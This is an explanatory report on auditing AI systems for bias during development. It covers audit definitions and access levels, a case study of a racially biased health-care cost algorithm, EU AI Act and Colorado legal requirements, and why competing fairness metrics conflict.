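# Designing AI systems that can be audited and tested for bias during development

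## What it means to audit an AI system while it is being built

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment or a place in a medical programme. Most of these systems use machine learning. A developer gives a program many past cases, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it can predict some outcome for new ones. Past cases reflect how people were treated, and developers' choices also shape the system, so it may serve one group of people worse than another even if nobody intended it. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups, such as women and men or Black and White patients. Language models, the general-purpose systems that answer questions and write text on request, raise the same concern.

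An audit is one way to find such differences. Outsiders conducted some of the best-known bias audits after the systems were already on the market. In the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a face. The services misclassified darker-skinned women most often. The audit worked: *Examining the Black Box* (Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, 2020) reports that when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three services had new versions with smaller gaps. An audit during development looks for the same kind of fault before release, and the developer's design and records limit what it can check.

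### Audits, benchmarks and impact assessments

The word "audit" has no settled meaning in AI policy. As the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes, a law that calls for one may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous independent review with access to the data. An older engineering definition suits work during development better. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) takes it from a software standard published by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, which defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether "software products and processes" conform to regulations, plans and specifications. More generally, an audit is a structured, evidence-based assessment of a system, or of how its developer built it, against criteria stated in advance. The criteria have to come first because a developer who has already seen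 the results can usually find a standard that the system meets.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that an audit needs a specific, named target and that its purpose is to make somebody answer for the result. By that standard, a paper on fairness in the abstract and a study of a model that the researchers trained only to illustrate a point are both research, not audits.

A benchmark test is narrower than an audit because it ends with a score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as scoring a model's outputs against a fixed set of test items, usually automatically. An auditor may use a benchmark, but then has to ask whether the score meets the criterion for this particular system and whether the test measures what its name suggests. On the second question, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean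 and colleagues in which slightly less than half of the benchmarks had no reported rationale or evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure.

ISO (2025), the international standards body, describes an impact assessment as work to understand how a system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups or society at large. Much of this work is forecasting. The impact assessment for a hiring tool might record a concern that a timed video interview will disadvantage applicants with a speech impairment, whereas auditors would run the tool and measure whether it does. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK place risk assessments before deployment and bias audits after it. This order reflects common practice more than necessity, and the two organisations give the example of a company that audits its own hiring system for bias while building it.

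### What makes a system auditable

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the characteristics, processes and design features of an AI system that enable or facilitate an audit. Processes belong in the definition because an auditor needs to trace data and decisions as well as run the program.

People often say "transparency" or "explainability" when they mean auditability. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use is available. Explainability means that people can see and understand how the system reaches its results. A system can have either and still be hard to audit. For example, a developer might publish all its code and data but be unable to tell which version of the data produced the model now on sale. A neural network that nobody can explain may also be quite auditable, provided the auditor can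 test it, trace its data and read its logs. Transparency and explainability do help, and Verma and colleagues count both as contributors to auditability.

Their example of failure is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a US defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, so neither defendants nor independent experts could examine how it produced a score. Journalists at ProPublica could still compare scores with later outcomes, and in 2016 they reported that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as White ones. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias.

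### Who audits, and what they can see

An audit is internal if the developer's own staff carry it out and external if outsiders do, though usage varies here too. Birhane and colleagues classify auditors by contract, so they count a firm the developer hires as internal. They also insist that even an audit team inside the company must be separate from the engineers who built the system.

Raji and colleagues point out that internal auditors can examine training data and intermediate models, which companies often protect as trade secrets, whereas outsiders typically see only outputs. Internal auditors can also act before launch, and their findings can support a decision to abandon the product. However, Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not see internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,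 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their checks or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. The paper covers safety and security at the companies with the most capable models, not bias, but bias teams probably face the same pressure. External audits can also take place before release, but they tend to come later because the developer controls access to the system.

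What an auditor can find depends on what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) supplies the usual terms for the kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values the model computes while it handles an input). With outside-the-box access, the auditor can see how the developer made the system, including its data, code, documents and internal test results.

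### The stages of development

Bias can enter at any point from the first idea to release, and each point leaves different evidence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that a fixation on data encourages developers to believe they can simply "remove" bias from a dataset and be done. It recommends dividing development into stages, using a framework by Suresh and Guttag (2021), and looking for harm at each one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the remedies also differ by stage. For example, collecting more records does not fix a badly chosen target.

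Development begins with **choosing what to predict**. Employers have no direct record of who is a good employee, so a hiring tool has to predict something they do record, such as a supervisor's rating, which may reflect the supervisor's prejudices. At this stage an auditor can examine the system's written purpose, the prediction target, the alternatives the team rejected and its reasons. Researchers have given this stage little attention. Of the 95 studies of software fairness in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), six dealt with defining the problem and 31 with developing the model.

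**Collecting data** comes next. The auditor can check where the records came from and which groups they leave out or barely cover. If people labelled the data, the auditor should read their instructions as closely as their answers. Some researchers now use the term "instruction bias" for bias introduced by whoever wrote the task, not by the workers who followed it.

In **training**, the developer chooses an architecture and an objective, and the program fits itself to the data. An auditor can examine these choices along with the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that compressing a model so that it needs less computing power can lower its accuracy for minorities. Language models go through more steps than a hiring tool does. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) lists pre-training, fine-tuning on smaller, task-specific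 datasets, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second "reward model" guides the first towards preferred answers. An auditor who has checkpoints from before and after each step can find out where a disparity appeared.

Developers usually train several candidates and **select a model** by comparing them on test data. *ECHO* (2025) describes how disparities can go unnoticed at this step because the test data do not represent the people who will use the system or because the measure is unsuitable. For example, HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, relates differently to later complications in people of different ancestries, so a single model for everyone may perform well on average but badly for some groups. The auditor should ask which candidates the developers rejected, on what measure, and how each candidate performed for each group.

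**Integrating the model** into a product adds a threshold for action, a screen and often a person who can overrule the result. The auditor can now test the whole product. Before **release**, the auditor can check whether the documented use and the people in the tests match the setting and people the system will serve. In India, fingerprint readers were designed under controlled conditions, but officials installed them in food ration shops where many customers were labourers with worn fingerprints. A wrong rejection does more harm when the operator treats it as final.

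At several of these stages the auditor will measure a disparity, which does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. Suppose a tool invites 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants to interview. Whether that gap breaks the law depends on the rules that apply and on the reasons for the gap, which the two percentages don't show. Verma and colleagues quote the researcher Jakob Mökander, who describes tests of outputs as good for "gathering evidence about unlawful discrimination". Equal rates also don't prove that a system is lawful. To reach them, a developer may have to treat very similar people differently because of their group, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that the law sometimes prohibits this.

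### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A case from US health care shows how much the first stage can matter. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are scarce, so a commercial algorithm scores patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm using its inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders seldom get, together with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

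The algorithm did not use race, but it had the wrong target, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. Sicker people cost more to treat, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the US health system spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

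An accuracy test would have missed this because it compares predictions with the recorded target, which was cost. The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so breaking the accuracy results down by race would not have helped either. The auditor had to compare the scores with patients' health, which the algorithm was never meant to predict.

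How much difference would a correction have made? To estimate it, the researchers simulated a programme without the bias. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill at the margin. Black patients' share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the figure that most accounts repeat, sometimes as if it were the result of retraining the model on a better target. The researchers did retrain models as well, on three different targets, with a smaller though still large effect:

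| Target the model learned to predict | Share of all costs found in the top-risk group | Share of active chronic conditions found there | Black patients in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted reasonably well, so a team that chose among them on accuracy alone would have had little reason to notice the last column. Once someone had found the fault, it was simple to fix. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the same data and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess illness of Black patients at a given score by 84%.

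An auditor at the design stage could have raised the problem before anyone trained a model, by asking whether spending tracks illness equally well for every group. Researchers had known for at least two decades that it does not. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue more generally that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to establish who chose the target, what the alternatives were and why the proxy represents the goal. Asking about spending would not have settled the choice of target by itself. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable on its face, since the programme existed partly to save money. But an early audit would have forced the hospital and the developer to decide what the programme was for while that decision was still easy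 to change.

### Why an early audit cannot be the last

The weakness of an early audit is that the system will still change. The developer may retrain the model a week later, and customers may then use it in ways nobody tested. Brundage and colleagues, again writing about safety and security, say that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it is valid and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. The same reasoning applies to bias, so a finding about one checkpoint is not evidence about the next one until somebody repeats the test.

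Some systems keep learning from their users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Verma and colleagues discuss, began to post racist and sexist messages within 24 hours of its release in 2016, after people deliberately fed it such material. Even a system that stays the same needs to be checked again, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes functional audits whose sole purpose is to check that a system still performs as intended after deployment.

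Doctors served as a human check on the health-care algorithm. They received the details of every patient who scored above the 55th percentile and decided whom to enrol, so in principle they could have corrected the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen the sickest of them. No audit before release could have measured how little the doctors' decisions would change the result, because they had not yet seen any scores.

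## What the law requires before release

The European Union's 2024 AI Act will require providers of systems that rank job applicants or score borrowers to look for bias, and act on what they find, before release. These duties do not apply yet, and when they do, most of these providers will check their own compliance. In the United States, Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination, but repealed it in 2026 before it took effect.

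### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits. It also qualifies if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as the EU's medical devices regulation, or a safety component of such a product, and the product has to pass an outside check before sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the rules after the changes of July 2026.

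A general-purpose language model is on neither list, but a tool that uses one to rank job applicants is high-risk. The company that markets the tool is its provider.

Providers classify their own systems. The provider of an Annex III system may claim an exemption if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate them from personal data, do not qualify, so a tool that scores applicants should rarely be exempt. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to the authorities on request.

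These requirements were all due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I. The lawmakers said they did this because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and starting anyway would have raised compliance costs too much.

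A provider can also keep selling a particular model without meeting the new requirements if it lawfully put at least one unit on the EU market before the relevant date. Once the provider significantly changes the design, all the requirements apply. The European Parliament and Council present this as legal clarity, but it also gives providers a reason to release early and then put off redesigns, perhaps including ones that would reduce a disparity.

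The Act exempts research, testing and development that happen before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. But a provider cannot lawfully market a high-risk system unless it can show where the data came from, what it tested and against which threshold. This evidence is hard to produce after development if the provider did not record it along the way.

### Risk management and testing

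The provider starts with a risk management system under Article 9. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them, repeating these steps throughout the system's life. A risk of discrimination belongs in the analysis because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes freedom from discrimination, although Article 9 does not contain the word "bias".

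The Act also ranks the remedies. A provider should first remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It should then control what it cannot remove, and inform or train the deployer about the rest. If a timed video interview disadvantages applicants with a speech impairment, dropping the time limit would be a design measure, offering a written alternative would be a control, and a warning in the manual would only inform the employer. Whatever risk remains must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes that judgment, but under self-assessment it will be the provider.

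The provider only has to address risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it is not responsible for prejudice in the employer's own interviews. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but this duty to "give consideration" does not require any particular result.

Article 9(8) comes closest to requiring an audit against criteria stated in advance. Providers must test at suitable points throughout development, and in any case before release, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider of a hiring tool might decide before testing that it must be 95% confident that the selection rates of women and men differ by less than five percentage points. A team that sets a limit of eight points after seeing a gap of seven has broken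 the rule. However, the Act does not prescribe the metric or the threshold, and the European standard on bias that should help with both, prEN 18283, is still a draft.

### Examining the data for bias

Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test the model. Under paragraph 2(f), the provider must examine these data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider should pay special attention to feedback, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a fraud detector that sends inspectors to one neighbourhood will receive more records of fraud from that neighbourhood. Under paragraph 2(g), the provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it has identified. Article 4a, added in 2026, allows providers to use sensitive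 personal data for this work under strict conditions.

The article also requires the data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system. The data must also reflect where and in what setting the system will be used, so a provider could not assume that data from one country's job market would suit another's. If the developer wrote the system's rules by hand instead of training a model, these requirements apply only to the test data.

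Paragraph 2(d) requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The US health-care algorithm rested on the assumption that spending measures need. If its provider had been required to write that assumption down, an auditor could at least have challenged it. Paragraph 2(d) does not require the provider to test its assumptions, although the bias examination under 2(f) might lead it to do so.

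Article 10 covers data, but a disparity can arise later, for instance when the developer compresses the model. To catch that, an auditor has to rely on the testing duty in Article 9 and on Article 13, which requires the instructions for deployers to state the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Osborne Clarke's text shows that the amendments kept that qualifier. A provider could therefore examine its data carefully, report one overall accuracy figure and argue that a breakdown by group was not appropriate. Its duty to manage risks to fundamental rights weakens that argument, but the Act does not explicitly rule it out.

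### Quality management

In addition to the technical documentation that Article 11 and Annex IV require for each system, Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for the whole organisation. Good tests on one model do not show that a company will test the next one, so the policies must specify which examinations and tests staff carry out before, during and after development, and how often. They must also cover how the company acquires, labels, filters and stores data, handles changes to a system and keeps records, and state which managers and staff are responsible for each of these tasks.

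Smaller companies may do this on a smaller scale, but with the same rigour. If banks and other financial institutions already follow the EU's internal governance rules for financial services, the law treats most of Article 17 as fulfilled. They still have to set up risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents under the AI Act. An auditor of a credit-scoring model may therefore find the testing procedures in governance documents that the bank wrote for its financial supervisor, and those documents may not discuss bias.

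### Self-assessment or an outside body

Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment under Article 43. The route depends on the type of system:

| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, welfare and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider (Annex VI) | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
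| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body (Annex VII) | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Self-assessment under Annex VI has three steps. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. Second, it examines its technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Third, it checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring after release match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, by which it accepts legal responsibility, attaches the CE mark and registers the system. An authority can demand the evidence later, but nobody outside the company takes part in the assessment or has to read the evidence before release.

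For biometrics, such as remote face recognition, the answer turns on technical standards. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows it enjoys a presumption that it meets the matching legal requirements. Common specifications are the Commission's own substitute where no adequate standard exists. A biometrics provider must go to a notified body in any of these cases:

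- neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available
- the provider has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it
- common specifications exist and the provider has not applied them
- the EU has published the standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

The standards are late. If they are still missing in December 2027, every new biometric system in Annex III will need outside assessment. A notified body does this assessment unless the system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, in which case the market surveillance authority, a public regulator, does it.

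AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product. If that law lets manufacturers rely on standards instead of an outside body, they can still do so, provided the standards also cover the AI Act's requirements. When a notified body takes part, it has the powers in Annex VII to access data and models.

The result is a little odd if the concern is bias, because a face-recognition system may need an outside assessor but a tool that rejects thousands of job applicants never does. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can move hiring, credit and the other self-assessed uses to Annex VII, in whole or in part, after considering how well self-assessment protects fundamental rights and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. It would need evidence on self-assessment, which will not exist until some time after December 2027.

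The provider must repeat either kind of assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, expected changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years.

### What a notified body can see

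*Annex VII*, on the European Commission's AI Act help site, details what the notified body (the outside assessor) can demand. Its access increases in steps, and it needs a stronger justification for the last step than for the earlier ones.

The assessment body begins with the technical documentation and quality management documents. It then gets full access to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and limited to what its task requires. The provider may give this access remotely, for example through a programming interface, with security safeguards. With the records, an assessor can count how many women or older people are in the training set, check a sample of the labels and look for columns that stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes.

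If the documents and data leave questions open, the body can require further evidence or tests from the provider. If it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory, it must carry out adequate tests itself. For example, if a provider tested a face-recognition system mostly on light-skinned men, an assessor could run the system on a more varied set of photographs rather than accept the provider's assurance that the results apply to other people.

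Annex VII allows the notified body to access "the training and trained models", including their parameters, only if the access is necessary to assess conformity, the body has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and it has made a reasoned request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. In auditors' terms, Annex VII puts outside-the-box access first, tests of the system's behaviour second and white-box access last. This order is sensible for many bias questions about a hiring or face-recognition system, since data and outputs usually reveal a disparity more directly than weights do. The drawback is that an assessor has to prove that the other methods have failed before it can find out whether examining the weights would have revealed more.

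A provider whose system fails the assessment gets a refusal with detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. On a plain reading, the provider cannot fix the problem by adjusting the threshold for one group after training, because the data would still fall short. The provider also cannot easily seek a more lenient assessor, because it must declare in each application that it has not applied to any other notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about the certificates they refuse.

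After certification, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The body also audits the quality management system periodically, may run more tests on certified systems, and may enter the premises where staff design, develop and test them. On paper, Annex VII gives outside assessors much of what they would need for a serious bias audit during development, but few of the systems that make decisions about people will go through it.

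### The Colorado law that never took effect

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the state's 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado chose this duty of care instead of an approval procedure. *The Colorado AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covers "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on grounds such as age, disability and ethnicity.

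A developer that took certain steps would be presumed to have used reasonable care, though an opponent could rebut the presumption. As one of these steps, it had to document how it had evaluated the system for performance and mitigation of discrimination before supplying it to anyone, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Deployers had to assess the system's impact and review it for discrimination every year. HR Dive reported that they also had to assess its impact within 90 days of a modification. A developer or deployer that found the system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

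Colorado's act, like the EU's self-assessment, did not require an outside auditor. But it tied the paperwork to discrimination more closely than the AI Act does. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a change to a system as a "substantial modification" if the change created any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A developer could not have applied that test without checking each new version for bias.

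None of this came into force. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the act, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that had support from both parties.

### What the replacement keeps

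Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. Developers must give deployers a description of the intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations and risks, and instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also announce updates likely to affect the system's outputs, and keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years.

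These records would help an auditor find out which version made a decision. They would not show whether anyone had tested it for bias, because the new act does not require such a test. The act requires developers to disclose only "known" limitations, so a developer that never compares results for men and women will have fewer to disclose. The 2024 duty also covered reasonably foreseeable risks.

The act gives more to people affected by a decision than to auditors. A deployer must announce that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the case, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply default to the system's output. These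 strict requirements matter because the doctors who could overrule the cost-based health-care algorithm hardly changed its results. However, the act exempts hospitals, health insurers and the firms that serve them from nearly all of these duties, except in employment decisions, so the cost-based algorithm would probably have been exempt.

A court can still hold a developer or deployer liable under the state's existing discrimination laws and divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only for uses it intended or marketed, and it cannot use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to a customer. A developer therefore still has a financial reason to test for bias, but it decides for itself whether to do so and need not show anyone the results unless somebody sues.

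### The case for and against a duty to assess

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC says the state gave up the duty of care, deployers' risk management programmes and impact assessments, and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC calls these "important safety and testing requirements" and objects that the new act exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems. It also points out that only the attorney general can enforce the act.

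Another reason to assess a tool before release is that a rejected applicant cannot tell from one decision whether it treats groups differently. The applicant can learn the tool's name, its version and the types of data it used, but these details would not show that it rejects women twice as often as men. Notices and individual appeals can help correct a mistake in one person's file, but they rarely reveal a pattern like this. Finding it requires many applicants' results, and a lawsuit is hard to begin until someone has found it.

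Opponents of Colorado's original AI act objected partly to the burden it imposed. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the repeal to growing concern about overregulation, which led Colorado to set up a bipartisan committee that recommended the change. The narrower act that replaced it has raised similar concerns. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the draft rules go beyond the statute and are infeasible. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, staged dates. He also notes that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs.

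That last complaint is fair, and it applies to both sides. Nobody knows what the 2024 duties would have cost or how much discrimination they would have prevented, because no company had to carry them out. A cost estimate would also have to separate the tests from the reports and notices around them. Comparing outcomes across groups may be one of the cheaper items for a company that already has the relevant data.

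The 2024 act gave developers a strong reason to evaluate a system before any harm occurred and to document how they had done it, whereas existing law lets a victim sue afterwards. A second objection to the act, that it duplicated existing law, overlooks this difference. The objection is based on the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination as treatment or impact that was already unlawful. IAPP's analysis calls such discrimination "doubly illegal".

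EPIC reports that xAI challenged Colorado's original act as a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that the US Justice Department moved to join the case. A rule against unequal impact can push developers to adjust a system by race or sex. This is a serious argument about how a developer may correct a disparity, but it has much less force against a duty to measure one and record the result. A state could enact that narrower duty without prescribing any remedy. Colorado's replacement act dropped both the rule against unequal impact and the duty to measure it. The repeal may have made the lawsuit moot, so there may be no ruling on what the Constitution allows.

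The dispute has since moved to the rules under the new act. In October 2026, EPIC and two other consumer groups asked the state for stronger rules. California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### Audits of frontier developers

Illinois has gone further than Colorado on outside audits, but its law addresses a different danger. Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026, applies to large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The audits start on 1 January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort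 to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

According to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), auditors will look at the framework that developers must publish for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which covers cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. The law also sets terms for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. An auditor could find a company fully compliant even if its model gives worse career advice to women, because the audit does not cover such bias. Rules on access and publication would be just as useful for bias audits, and New York City's law on hiring tools is so far the better-known American attempt to require bias audits.

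The main proposals in Congress also concern frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

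## Choosing the bias measure and the pass mark

The AI Act requires providers to set a metric and a threshold before they test, but leaves both choices to them. The choice of metric can decide the result, because a model can show no difference between two groups on one reasonable metric and a large difference on another. When the groups differ in the outcome the model predicts, better engineering usually cannot make it pass every metric at once.

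### One hiring tool, several answers

Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 500 are qualified for the job, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 are qualified. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups. It therefore picks 400 qualified and 50 unqualified people from group A, and 160 qualified and 80 unqualified people from group B.

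The usual bias measures all come from five quantities, which an auditor calculates separately for each group:

- the base rate, p = qualified applicants ÷ all applicants
- the selection rate, S = selected applicants ÷ all applicants
- the true-positive rate, T = qualified applicants selected ÷ all qualified applicants
- the false-positive rate, F = unqualified applicants selected ÷ all unqualified applicants
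- the precision, V = qualified applicants selected ÷ all selected applicants.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | S(A) − S(B) | 45% | 24% | 21 percentage points |
| Impact ratio | S(B) ÷ S(A) | 45% | 24% | 0.53 |
| Equal true-positive rates | T(A) = T(B) | 80% | 80% | Equal |
| Equal false-positive rates | F(A) = F(B) | 10% | 10% | Equal |
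| Predictive parity | V(A) = V(B) | 89% | 67% | 22 points apart |

A developer who had promised equal error rates could report a perfect score. A developer who had promised equal selection rates or equal precision would have to report a large failure, with the same tool and the same applicants. (Researchers also call equal true-positive rates "equal opportunity" and equal false-positive rates "predictive equality". A model with both has "equalised odds".)

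The measures give different results because they correspond to different complaints. Qualified applicants in both groups have the same 80% chance of selection, so those in group B have no complaint about the true-positive rate. A recruiter will notice the lower precision for group B, where one in three people selected is unqualified, compared with one in nine for group A. The recruiter may then start to distrust the tool's recommendations for group B. Anyone who looks at the whole shortlist will see nearly twice as many people from group A.

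How the system is used also matters. In hiring, a false positive gives an unqualified applicant an interview, which does that person little harm. In welfare fraud detection, a false positive puts an innocent claimant under investigation, so an auditor of a fraud detector should care much more about F.

Three of the measures also depend on knowing who is qualified. If "qualified" means that past managers rated similar people well, the managers' prejudices become part of the test. Suppose 100 of the 800 people in group B whom the records call unqualified could in fact do the job, and the tool selects 10% of them, the same rate as for everyone labelled unqualified. The true-positive rate for group B is then 170 out of 300, or 57%, but the rate in the audit report is still 80%. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost had the same weakness, because its accuracy looked equal only when measured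 against a biased target. Employers also rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, which makes T and F hard to estimate from ordinary hiring records. Selection rates don't require these labels, which is one reason regulators and auditors use them so often.

### Why the measures conflict

The hiring example is not a coincidence of its numbers. Take any one group. Selected qualified people make up pT of the group, because a share p is qualified and the tool picks a share T of those. Selected unqualified people make up (1 − p)F. Precision is therefore:

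V = pT ÷ [pT + (1 − p)F]

Dividing V by 1 − V gives a simpler version:

V ÷ (1 − V) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [T ÷ F]

The left-hand side is the number of qualified people selected for each unqualified one. On the right, p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of qualified applicants for each unqualified one in the pool, and T ÷ F is how many times more likely the tool is to select a qualified applicant than an unqualified one. In the example, T ÷ F is 8 for both groups. Group A has one qualified applicant for each unqualified one, so the tool selects eight qualified applicants for each unqualified one, a precision of 89%. Group B has one qualified applicant for every four unqualified, so the tool selects two qualified applicants for each unqualified one, a precision of 67%. If the error rates are equal, groups with different base rates must also differ in precision.

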